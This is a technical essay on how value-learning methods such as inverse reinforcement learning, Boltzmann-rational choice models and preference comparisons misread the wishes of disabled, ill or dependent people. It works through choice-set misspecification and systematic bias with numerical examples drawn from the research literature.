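# How value learning treats dependent or impaired people

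## How value learning models a person

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer a person's values or goals from what the person does, says or approves, so that the system can serve them. That person is called the principal. Value learning is useful because people are bad at writing down what they want in a form that a machine can pursue. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. Designers may be able to avoid such mistakes by having the machine learn the goal from people's behaviour.

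Value learning aims to do more than imitate a person, since a system that copies someone can at best do as well as they do. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the hope that a system could learn what people care about and then pursue it more capably than they can. That added capability also makes mistakes more serious. If a woman never goes upstairs, a system that copies her will stay downstairs too, but a more capable system that wrongly concludes she dislikes the upper floor may rearrange her house to avoid it.

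### From behaviour back to values

In each method, the system observes a person's choices, assumes a rule by which values lead to choices, and uses that rule to infer the values that would have produced the choices it observed. It represents those values as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or course of action according to how much the person values it.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. They found that even under this strong assumption, a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, always including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally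 good. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic that prefers the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

People also act on their beliefs, which makes their values harder to infer from their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Only prior information about Ben can distinguish the two. A system can therefore never infer a person's values from behaviour alone, and its conclusions depend partly on what its designer assumes about the person.

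Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected to inverse reinforcement learning on other grounds. They argued that a robot should learn a person's reward function without adopting it as its own. If the person wants coffee every morning, the robot should fetch coffee rather than want it for itself. They also argued that silently watching an expert is not the best way to learn. They proposed a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is.

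In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either fifty of each or ninety of one kind. The human gives paperclips a weight θ between 0 and 1 and gives staples the rest. Suppose that people with θ below one third make two staples, people with θ above two thirds make two paperclips, and everyone else makes one of each. If the robot initially treats all values of θ as equally likely and sees the human make two staples, it infers that θ is below one third, uses the average of that range, one sixth, and makes ninety staples.

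The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. Someone with θ = 0.49 likes staples slightly better and would make two of them if she were alone. With the robot watching, she should make one of each, because fifty of each are worth more to her than ninety staples. This is an attractive picture of cooperation, but a demanding one for the human, who has to know her own θ and foresee how the robot will interpret her action. Her θ also cannot change, because the formal definition makes the reward parameters "static".

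### A rule that allows for mistakes

Nobody acts optimally all the time, and a method that assumes otherwise has to explain every slip as a preference. The field therefore moved quickly to a more forgiving rule, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, people choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially with an option's value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the general form. Slightly simplified, the probability that a person with reward function *r* picks option *c* from the set *C* is

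$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here *C* should be the choice set, the options the person could actually have chosen, but in practice the system uses its own assumption about what those were. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, the probability of picking it is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)$, which is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5.

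To run the rule backwards, the system can use Bayes' rule, the approach of Ramachandran and Amir (2007) in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It gives each candidate reward function a prior probability $P(r)$ and then reweights the candidates by how well each one predicted the choice:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r', C)\, P(r')}$$

Suppose a household robot thinks a woman is equally likely to value tea one unit above coffee or coffee one unit above tea. She then drinks tea at breakfast. At β = 1, the robot's probability that she prefers tea rises from 50% to 73%, and after three such breakfasts it reaches 95%. At β = 5, one breakfast raises it to 99.3%. The robot would calculate the same probabilities if a nurse had brought the tea and the robot wrongly counted coffee as an option.

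In the formula, β and the reward appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β changes no prediction. The formula therefore cannot distinguish a person who cares a great deal about the outcome but chooses unreliably from one who hardly cares but chooses reliably. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a system cannot identify β from choices alone and needs a calibration task whose reward it already knows. Much of the earlier work skipped this step. Ghosal and colleagues list influential papers that left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, and others that fixed it at a convenient value.

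Jeon and colleagues apply the formula both to deliberate demonstrations and to behaviour that reveals information unintentionally. When someone switches a robot off, they treat this as a choice between switching it off and doing nothing, and as evidence against whatever the robot was about to do. The state of a room can also be evidence. If shoes are lined up at the entrance, somebody must have wanted them that way, but in a home with a paid carer, that may not be the person the robot serves.

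### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrating a task can be hard, and judging someone else's attempt is often easier. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which they preferred. People could also call the clips equally good or say that they were unable to compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. From the remaining answers they fitted a reward function with a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

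$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp(r(A))}{\exp(r(A)) + \exp(r(B))}$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with two options and β set to 1. The paper compares it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Developers use the same rule to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the canonical way to build a reward model, the component that scores a chatbot's answers. Developers modify a language model to output a single number, then train it to score the answers raters preferred above the ones they rejected. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Research on control tasks also still uses the rule. For example, *PrefMoE* (2026), which learns rewards from comparisons between stretches of behaviour, starts from the same equation.

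Comparisons remove one uncertainty, because they show exactly which two options the rater considered. But they introduce another, because the rater is usually not the beneficiary, the person who bears the consequences of the system's behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the framework does not specify whose preferences a system should learn, and that the usual practice is to fit one reward function to many raters who disagree.

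### What has to be true of the person

These inferences are correct only if the person could have chosen the alternatives the system counts, judges them without systematic error, has stable values that her situation did not produce, and chooses for herself.

Researchers know that these are simplifications, though they have examined some more closely than others. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a system may get an unobserved choice set wrong, and Freedman and colleagues (2021) devote *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to that mistake. (Misspecification is a mismatch between the system's model of a person and how the person in fact behaves.)

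The Boltzmann formula treats a person's errors as random. One way to derive it, which Kaufmann and colleagues set out, is to add a random disturbance to the value of each option and assume the person takes the option with the highest total. These disturbances favour no option over another, but someone whose anxiety makes every outing look dangerous errs consistently in one direction, and the formula has no term for that. Ghosal and colleagues found, in simulations and in a study with real users, that fitting β to the person's own data improved the inference even where the errors were systematic. They also found that overestimating a person's rationality does more damage than underestimating it. But a lower β only makes the system less confident, without indicating which way the person errs.

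Whether a person's values are stable is more contested. The essay *Humans aren't agents: what then for value learning?* argues that what people appear to value depends on where they are. The same person behaves as if he wants fresh fruit when he is among wild plants, but eats crisps when a bag is nearby. On this view, no single level of description reveals his true values. A commenter under *What is ambitious value learning?* raised a related worry, that different life experiences would leave someone with different values. The author replied that one could start from the person as he is today, but thought that if different experiences really do lead to different values, no method could find a true human utility function.

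The assumption that the person chooses for herself gets the least attention. The assistance game includes it by definition, since the person who acts is also the one whose reward counts. Jeon and colleagues mention in closing that most systems affect several parties and that nobody has settled how to combine their preferences ethically. But that question concerns several people who each choose, and it leaves open what to do about a person who does not choose at all.

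Researchers keep the Boltzmann model in large part because it is convenient: its simple closed form makes it easy to fit to data. Jeon and colleagues also show that if all one knows is that a person gets, on average, within some margin of the best available outcome, the Boltzmann distribution adds the fewest further assumptions. Kaufmann and colleagues report a theoretical analysis by Skalse and Abate in which the Boltzmann model withstood quite a range of misspecifications, whereas the assumption of perfect optimality withstood none. Some model is also unavoidable, because an observed choice is not evidence of a person's values without a rule linking values to behaviour. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not show that the model's errors fall evenly across people. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of its user may infer a worse reward than a designer could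 have written by hand.

### Dependence, impairment and care

A person is dependent when they rely on others for basic needs or for decisions, whether temporarily or for life. A principal who does so is a dependent principal. An impairment is the loss or absence of a bodily, sensory or mental ability that most adults have. Dependence and impairment often occur together, but a person can have one without the other. A healthy infant depends on others for everything but has no impairment, while a blind lawyer has an impairment but may run her own life entirely. A care relation is the continuing relationship between someone who needs help with basic needs or decisions and the people who give it. It usually gives the helpers some power over the person's daily life, even if only through choices such as what food to buy.

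A model of the person as an able adult who decides alone is wrong about everyone for part of their life, and about some people for all of it. Every adult was once a child whom others fed, dressed and overruled. Many people spend weeks or years ill or injured, and many who reach old age become frail or confused before they die.

Different kinds of dependence put different assumptions in doubt. Paralysis, weakness or poor sight mainly affects whether the person could have chosen the alternatives. Delirium, dementia, addiction and severe depression can each push a person's judgement steadily in one direction, so their errors may not be random. Long reliance on a family or an institution may have produced the person's preferences, as when a resident stops wanting what nobody offers. Childhood, serious illness and ageing can change what a person values, so last year's evidence may mislead. Infancy,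 profound cognitive disability and unconsciousness leave someone else to choose. These categories overlap. A man who moved into a nursing home after a stroke may be unable to reach the menu card, misjudge what he can safely swallow, have stopped asking for a late breakfast long ago, and eat what his daughter chose for him.

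## When inability is read as preference

People often do less than they want because they cannot do more. A man who eats with his fingers may dislike cutlery or may be unable to grip it, and his behaviour looks the same either way. A value-learning system is usually committed to one explanation before it observes him, because it assumes in advance which options he had.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a case in which a robot infers the opposite of what a person wants. Someone is using a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, which requires coordinating the arm's many joints. Suppose the user is a disabled woman whose best attempt still spills 75% of the coffee. She shows the robot this attempt, hoping it will account for her difficulty controlling the arm. Because the robot assumes she could have steered the arm through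 any movement it is built to make, it infers that she wants the coffee on the floor.

### Why the choice set sits in the denominator

The denominator of the Boltzmann-rational formula adds up every option in the choice set, so each option the system adds makes what the person did less probable, by an amount that depends on the reward function under consideration. If the woman wants the cup upright, a level carry would have been far more attractive to her than a 75% spill, so counting it as available makes her attempt look very unlikely. If she wants the coffee spilled, the level carry was unattractive, and counting it changes little.

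To put numbers on this, let the possible outcomes be spills of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and write *s* for the share spilled. The robot considers two reward functions, "upright", worth 1 − *s*, and "spill", worth *s*. It starts by treating them as equally likely and uses β = 5. The probability of her attempt if she wants the cup upright is then

$$P(75\% \mid \text{upright}, C) = \frac{e^{5 \times 0.25}}{\sum_{s \in C} e^{5(1-s)}}$$

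and only the set *C* depends on what the robot believes about her abilities.

| Outcomes the robot assumes she could produce | Chance of a 75% spill if she wants it upright | Chance of a 75% spill if she wants it spilled | Resulting probability that she wants it upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | 1.7% | 20.5% | 8% |
| 75 and 100% | 78% | 22% | 78% |
| 75% only | 100% | 100% | 50% |

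Her behaviour and her wishes are the same in every row. More evidence does not help a robot with the wrong choice set. If she repeats the attempt twice more, the estimate of the robot that assumes she can reach all five outcomes drops from 8% to less than 0.1%, while the estimate of the robot that knows her limits rises to 98%.

Lowering β, the usual way to allow for human error, does not correct the inference either. At β = 1, the robot that assumes all five outcomes are possible assigns a probability of 38% to "upright". As β falls towards zero, that probability approaches 50% but never exceeds it. Jonnavittula and Losey make the same point about their version of the example.

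### The case for assuming less ability

Physical limits differ so much between users that a robot will always get somebody's choice set wrong. Jonnavittula and Losey argue that the robot should err towards underestimating the choice set. Most earlier methods overestimate it for almost everyone, because they include every movement the robot can make.

Their proof concerns a person who always takes the best option open to her. The robot keeps a reward function only if, under that function, what she did was the best option in the set it assumes she had. If the set contains things she cannot do, one of them may be better under her true reward function than what she did. The robot then rules out that function and can become certain of a false one. If the set is instead too small but still includes what she did, the robot never rules out her true reward function, because the best of everything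 she could do is also the best of any smaller set that includes it. The worst that can happen is that the set contains only what she did. Every reward function then explains her behaviour equally well, and the robot ends with the beliefs it started with, as in the last row of the table.

A robot may still not learn the woman's limits after watching her for a long time, because she is trying to succeed and so rarely shows how badly things can go. Suppose she can only tilt the cup or flip it over completely, and β is 5. Each demonstration then has at most a 0.7% chance of ending in a flipped cup, so the chance that the robot sees even one flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Until it sees one, it has no direct evidence that tilting the cup was the better of her two options.

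Jonnavittula and Losey have the robot generate the missing alternatives. For each demonstration, it computes variations that the same person could plausibly have produced. Some contain small random errors, some use fewer joystick commands, and some keep the commands steadier. The robot adds these variations to the choice set with the demonstrations and applies the ordinary formula. Careless versions of the coffee run spill more than the woman's own run, which kept the cup closer to level, so the robot infers that she was trying to keep it level.

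The method was first tested on simulated people in four environments. One could see only a short distance, others were limited in how often they could change their commands, and another had to guide three race cars while controlling one at a time. The method recovered the intended goal from these poor demonstrations, whereas a robot that assumed people could give any demonstration tended to be overconfident.

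Ten students at Virginia Tech, with an average age of 22, then taught a seven-jointed arm three tasks with a two-axis joystick, giving three to five demonstrations of each. The robot estimated the goal more accurately with the new method than with the two it replaced, its behaviour was closer to what the students had wanted, and they rated it higher. The paper does not report that any of them was disabled. The experimenters created the limits through the controls, by blocking rotation of the gripper, adding noise to the arm's motion, or making the cup tilt whenever the arm crossed the table. The study is fair evidence that the inference works when the limit is fixed and the same for everybody, but it did not test limits that change, as a person's own may with fatigue, pain or the time of day.

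### When a wrong choice set does most harm

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, ends with the advice that designers should err towards a large choice set, but in its opening example a robot goes wrong by including an option the person didn't notice. A shop sells two packets of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging. A robot that thinks he saw both infers that he likes flashy packaging and paying more for fewer peanuts. Robots would have many chances to make this mistake with someone who has poor sight.

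The researchers studied the problem in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some squares and a goal in the far corner. A simulated person demonstrates the best route among the options she has, and the robot interprets that route as if she had a different set of options. The researchers then compare the robot's own route with the one it would have taken had it known her real options. Regret is how much worse the robot's route scores on the person's true reward function. Negative regret means that assuming the wrong options happened to produce a better route.

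They sorted the errors into five classes by how the two sets differ and whether the person could have given the best demonstration in either set. They ran 24 random cases of each class, and the mean regret was as follows.

| What the robot gets wrong | The person could give the best demonstration | The person could not |
|---|---|---|
| It omits options she has | 0.04 | cannot occur |
| It adds options she lacks | −0.04 | 0.23 |
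| It does both | −0.001 | 2.06 |

One cell is empty because a robot that only omits options never includes one the person lacks. Median regret was zero in every class, so in most cases the error did not change how well the robot's route served the person. A few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of almost 25, raised the mean to 2.06.

In the disastrous cases, the person's demonstration was the worst option in the robot's set. In one of the paper's examples, both routes open to her are long and cross a lot of lava, and she picks the slightly less bad one. The robot's set includes that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the worse route she rejected, so the robot infers that she likes both lava and long journeys. The same thing happens in the coffee example if the robot assumes the woman could spill 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the coffee but not all of it. Its probability that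 she wants the cup upright falls from 8% to 2%.

Designers could easily make this double error about disabled users. Someone who has never watched a person with a weak grip pour a drink is likely to include the ordinary method among that person's options, though she cannot manage it, and to leave out the awkward methods she actually chooses between. Even a small error can cause regret. In a fifth grid, Freedman and colleagues had the robot assume the person had considered one route that she had not, and regret came to 0.67.

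The paper's most surprising result is that some errors about a person's choice set are neutral on average. The proof requires that the person give the same demonstration whichever of two choice sets she has, and that the robot be as likely to assume the first when she has the second as to assume the second when she has the first. Each harmful error is then matched by an opposite error that helps by the same amount, which is why the table shows 0.04 and −0.04. Neither condition holds for the woman with the coffee. Her demonstration depends on what she can do, and the error runs in one direction because robots assume typical ability and she has less.

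This also partly reconciles the two pieces of advice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan recommend a large set because adding options did no harm to people who could already give the best demonstration, and because a large set makes the double error less likely. For people who cannot give the best demonstration, adding options caused an average loss of 0.23. A robot that only omits options causes the loss of 0.04 shown in the table, whoever its user is. On these figures, assuming less ability is the better policy for disabled users. The evidence is thin, however, because the choice sets were random and the results within each class varied by far more than the difference between these averages.

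The papers also disagree about confidence. In the grid experiments, robots that omitted options tended to be overconfident and robots that added them tended to be underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey proved the reverse and then saw it in their simulations. The set-ups differ in several ways. For example, one proof assumes flawless choice, and the grid experiments drew choice sets at random rather than basing them on a particular limitation. Whether a robot ends up overconfident or underconfident probably depends on the case.

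Another reason to assume the person has fewer options is that the robot can detect an underestimate. If its set of options is too small, the person may one day do something outside it. Freedman and colleagues observe that such an "impossible" choice shows that the robot's model is wrong, and that the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. The robot cannot detect an overestimate this way, because everything the person does is already in the set.

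### What the cautious assumption costs

Assuming a person is less able than they are discards information, even when the robot reaches the right conclusion. Suppose a skilled user carries the coffee without spilling any. A robot that assumes he could have produced any of the five outcomes becomes 99% sure after this run that he wants the cup upright. A robot that assumes he could only have spilled 0 or 25% becomes 78% sure, and he has to repeat the run three more times before it is equally confident. Those repetitions are a burden for people who tire easily.

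The cautious robot can also draw the wrong conclusion about what a person wants. Imagine a man with full control of the arm who wants to pour away cold coffee and stops with a quarter of it left. If the robot assumes he could only have spilled 75 or 100%, it assigns a 78% probability to his having tried to keep the cup upright. The proof rules out this error because a perfect chooser who wanted to spill would have emptied the cup. But at β = 5, a person with all five options who wants to spill stops at 75% about one time in five. Since everyone chooses imperfectly, the guarantee that the robot will at worst learn nothing does not extend to real people.

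This second mistake is also more insulting, because the robot treats something the man did on purpose as a failed attempt at something else. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm probably tends to make this mistake too, because it compares people mainly with clumsier versions of themselves, which makes almost anything a person does look like an effort to do better.

### Robots that act while they infer

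In the coffee example, the robot learns first and acts later, but many assistive devices have to do both at once. Under shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person and a robot steer together, and the robot infers the person's goal during the movement.

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review how such systems work. People with severe motor impairments may control a robot through a two-axis joystick, a tube that registers sips and puffs of air, head tilts, gaze, or electrical signals from the brain or muscles. These channels are noisy and tiring to use, and they carry far fewer commands than an arm with seven joints can execute. The system therefore keeps a probability for each possible goal and updates it with every command. A common way of combining the two parties is a weighted sum,

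$$u_{\text{final}} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

where each *u* is a command, such as a velocity, and α is the robot's share of control. Many systems raise α as they become more confident about the goal.

Under that rule, a mistake about which options a person can choose can take control of the machine away from them. The review's example is a wheelchair that faces several doorways and infers the intended one from the first push on the joystick. Suppose the user instead has a head switch that registers only left and right, so she cannot point at the middle door. If the software assumes she can, it treats her "left" as evidence against the middle door, assigns a higher probability to the left one, and takes over more of the steering.

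Users may also be slow to notice that a robot has inferred the wrong goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of assistive robot arms, reports that people cannot tell which goal the robot has inferred, so they discover a mistake only when the arm has moved well away from where they wanted it, and then need a lot of effort to bring it back. The study proposes making the robot move in a way that reveals the inferred goal early, so that the user can correct it at once or relax if it is right.

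Shared control can still be useful, since steering every joint by hand is often impractical with such limited inputs. The review describes a system called ARAS that raised success in a picking task from 86% with manual steering to 92.8% among 23 participants. But Farhadi and colleagues also report a predictable trade-off, in which giving the robot more autonomy improves performance but weakens the user's feeling of being in control.

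### Estimating ability as well as intention

A robot can learn what a person is able to do instead of assuming too much or too little ability. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built a robot that estimates a person's goal and abilities together. It models ability as the probability that an action succeeds when the person tries it, and updates that probability after each success or failure. In simulation, its initial estimate was that the person was fully capable, and it corrected this estimate over several rounds.

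They tested it with 28 people from a university, who worked with a robot to collect the items on a shopping list that only the person could see. The rules barred participants from picking up a corrosive cleaning product, and the robot could not pick up small sweets. Participants could pick an item, do nothing, or signal that they wanted an item but could not take it. After four people were excluded for failing a consistency check, human-robot pairs scored significantly higher over the last three rounds when the robot modelled ability than when it inferred goals alone. Participants also reported trusting it more.

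The signal may be the most useful part of the design because it directly records whether a person doesn't want to do something or can't do it. The rest of the method needs failures to learn from. Someone who gave up trying to open jars years ago will not fail in front of the robot, so its model will still treat her as able to open them.

Sensors on the body can provide evidence that does not depend on failure. In *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) worked on a motorised brace that helps the elbow and wrist only as much as the wearer needs. When the arm strays from the expected path, the wearer may be aiming somewhere else or may lack the strength to follow it. The device gives unneeded help if it mistakes a new aim for weakness, and withholds support if it makes the opposite mistake.

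Their controller treats a persistent push against the device as evidence of a new aim, and a mismatch between how hard the muscles are working and how much force they produce as evidence of changed ability. In trials with three target heights and three loads, the average error in the estimated path was about 1 degree. It was 2.3 degrees when the device estimated aim and ability without separating the evidence, and 7.3 degrees when it assumed a fixed path and treated every deviation as a need for help. However, all nine participants were healthy, and the method relies on each wearer's calibrated relation between muscle activity and force, which a stroke or muscle disease can alter.

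*GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores that occupational therapists routinely give patients for grasp, grip and arm movement. It predicts from those scores which shoulder and elbow positions a person can reach unaided. This prediction is close to what a value learner needs for the physical part of the choice set, though GRACE does not infer preferences.

The researchers trained GRACE on 11 people aged 20 to 30, each tested in four conditions, one without restriction and three with resistance bands that imitated the effects of disorders such as stroke or multiple sclerosis. An occupational therapist scored their movements, and cameras recorded their actual reach. GRACE's predictions were better than those of a model that ignored the scores, including for people and types of limitation that were not in its training data. But GRACE could not reliably tell apart two people with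 the same condition. A robot that relies on it may be able to predict what people with a certain pattern of weakness can usually reach, but not what a particular person can reach.

*GRACE* also provides the best available evidence on what happens when a robot underestimates people's abilities. In simulated handovers, dressing, bathing and arm exercises, the researchers compared a robot that used the model's ordinary predictions with one that counted a position as reachable only if the model was at least 95% sure. The cautious robot completed more tasks but left the person less to do. In a test with a real arm, five of the original participants wore the bands again and took a remote control, a pill bottle and a water bottle from the robot. They reported a stronger sense of agency with GRACE than with a robot that assumed a reach of only 10 cm, and they succeeded more often than with one that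 assumed 30 cm. A robot that always brings the bottle to someone's hand will succeed almost every time, but it will never collect evidence that the person could have reached for it.

So far the evidence comes mostly from people who are not disabled. Even when designers consult disabled people, they may test with others. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) describes a project for people with severe motor disabilities. Potential users and their families commented on the design, but participants without motor impairments tested the physical robot.

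### Asking people what they meant

A robot that cannot tell inability from preference can also ask the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) starts from the observation that people may neglect part of a task in their demonstrations because it is physically difficult or because their attention was elsewhere. The method uses a separate β for each feature of the task instead of one for the whole person. A low β for the tilt of the cup would mean that the woman's demonstrations reveal little about how much tilt matters to her. The robot can then ask her about the tilt and skip the features that her demonstrations already settle.

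The form of the question matters as much as its content. Asking people to compare two clips makes the choice set clear, but comparing still takes effort, and their strength may be limited. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults, with an average age of 45, who had partial or complete paralysis from causes such as spinal cord injury, stroke and the motor neurone disease ALS. They watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then gave their views on its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing.

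Each participant used three methods, in varying order. The questionnaire took about four minutes, and describing their reactions in their own words took a little over six. The full set of pairwise comparisons required 153 judgements, but the researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41. Participants found free description less demanding than the comparisons on every measure of workload.

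Free description had a smaller advantage over the questionnaire, scoring better on mental and physical demand but slightly worse on effort and frustration. The researchers attribute the worse scores to one participant who came to it exhausted from the comparisons. The comparison method was also a weak baseline because it required users to compare every possible pair. Other methods use only the most informative pairs. Shankar and colleagues argue that these would still be too demanding for such users, but they did not test one.

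A language model turned the descriptions into rules for the robot. It sorted each person's remarks and medical background into the categories that occupational therapists use, wrote down what the person seemed to want and why, and then converted this into a series of yes-or-no conditions. The reason matters here because someone may want a slower robot out of physical necessity or simply to feel safe. Three occupational therapists reviewed the rules and found them safe and faithful to what people had said, and the participants mostly agreed. Nobody compared the robot's behaviour with what the other two methods would have produced.

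Underrating can easily return, as one of the therapists' criticisms shows. They marked the system down for not adjusting the robot on the basis of a diagnosis alone, before the person had commented. Adjusting it then might spare someone an unpleasant first encounter, but it would also replace her stated preference with a guess about people who share her diagnosis. GRACE's failure to distinguish such people suggests that the guess would often be poor.

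All ten participants could speak or type, and their answers ranged from 4 to 226 words. A four-word answer may come from someone who has few objections or from someone who finds every word hard work. People choose their words from a limited set of options, as they do their actions, and that set is smallest for people who communicate through slow or unreliable devices. The study did not include anyone in that group.

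## When impaired judgement is read as preference

A man spends most of his free evenings and most of his wages at a slot machine. He is physically able to walk past the arcade, so a system that counts going home among his options is correct, but it may still get his values wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the similar case of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoker's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values.

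Whether a wrong reward function matters depends on what the system is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system built to imitate someone can use any reward function that helps it do so. A system built to serve someone needs that person's true reward function. An assistant with the wrong one might, for example, remind the gambler when the arcade opens.

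### Errors that average out and errors that add up

The Boltzmann-rational model allows only for random error. For any positive β, however small, the model implies that the option a person chooses most often is the one they value most, so a system that uses it will eventually conclude this about everybody.

Suppose the gambler plays on eight evenings out of ten. The system starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that he values an evening's play one unit more than an evening at home or one unit less. At β = 1, those ten evenings raise its probability that he prefers to play to 99.8%. At β = 0.2, they raise it only to 77%, but a hundred evenings at the same rate raise it past 99.999%. Lowering β postpones the mistake, which can be useful while evidence is scarce, but does not prevent it.

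Depression can produce the same pattern in a different way. A woman may stay at home because she expects outings to go badly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model pessimism by multiplying the probability of each outcome by $e^{\omega x}$, where *x* is the outcome's value and ω is negative, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose four in five of her outings go well and one in five goes badly, and that a good outing is worth +1 to her and a bad one −1. On average an outing is worth +0.6. With ω = −1, she acts as if outings went well only 35% of the time and were worth −0.3 on average. She stays in, although she enjoys a good outing as much as someone who goes out every day. A system that allows only for random error will infer that she dislikes going out.

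### One behaviour, opposite values

The system's difficulty is easy to state in numbers. Suppose she goes out on 10% of days. Let staying in be worth 0 and going out be worth *v*, after subtracting the effort. The Boltzmann-rational model then gives

$$\frac{e^{\beta v}}{1+e^{\beta v}} = 0.1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta v = \ln\tfrac{1}{9} \approx -2.2$$

Going out has a net value of −2.2 to her if β = 1, and +2.2 if β = −1. A negative β means that the more something is worth to her, the less likely she is to do it. Both explanations predict that she will go out on 10% of days, so a thousand more days of observation would not separate them. A system that assumed β = 1 might help her decline invitations, while one that assumed β = −1 might offer her a lift.

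Nobody with depression acts against her values in everything. This woman drinks when she is thirsty and moves her hand away from a hot pan. A more realistic model keeps β at 1 and adds a bias *b* that applies only to outings, so she chooses as if going out were worth *v* + *b*. But the observations determine only the sum, which is −2.2. She may dislike outings and judge them accurately (*v* = −2.2, *b* = 0), or she may like them and badly underrate them (*v* = +1, *b* = −3.2).

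### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure, biases included, that turns values into actions. They also assume that the system has complete information about what the person would do in every situation, which is far more than any real system has. Even so, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is almost trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

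Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, although scientists use that preference to choose among the infinitely many curves that pass through any set of points. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and a program that already contains the behaviour needs only a few more lines to become one of several absurd explanations, all about as simple as an explanation can be. In one, the woman values nothing at all and stays in because that is what she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and values, at each moment, exactly what she is doing. In a third, she is perfectly irrational and hates exactly what she is doing.

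Their result about reversed values is more troubling. If we reverse the sign of every value in the true explanation of a person's behaviour, and change the planner so that it pursues the opposite of the values it receives, the two changes cancel out. The predicted behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly longer, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

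The proofs assume a programming language that can express such steps briefly, which most ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time, but these did not help. Part of their argument is a conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. They support it by pointing to how much detail a full account of human bias would need. For example, in one experiment, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The result about reversed values does not rely on this conjecture, so the woman's case remains unsolved even if it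 is false.

Yet people constantly judge each other's wishes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these beliefs, which they call normative assumptions. A neighbour who thinks the woman at home is missing out assumes that most people like some company and that low mood makes them underestimate how much they would enjoy it. The Boltzmann model with a positive β also contains a normative assumption, that people mostly do what is best by their own standards. The theorem allows sensible inferences about people who are ill, provided that somebody chooses the assumptions and can defend them.

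Evidence beyond a person's choices can help rule out some explanations of them. In an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's, Alice has a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. These explanations attribute opposite values to her. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But that observer would need to know which process in her brain stood for which estimate, which also takes interpretation.

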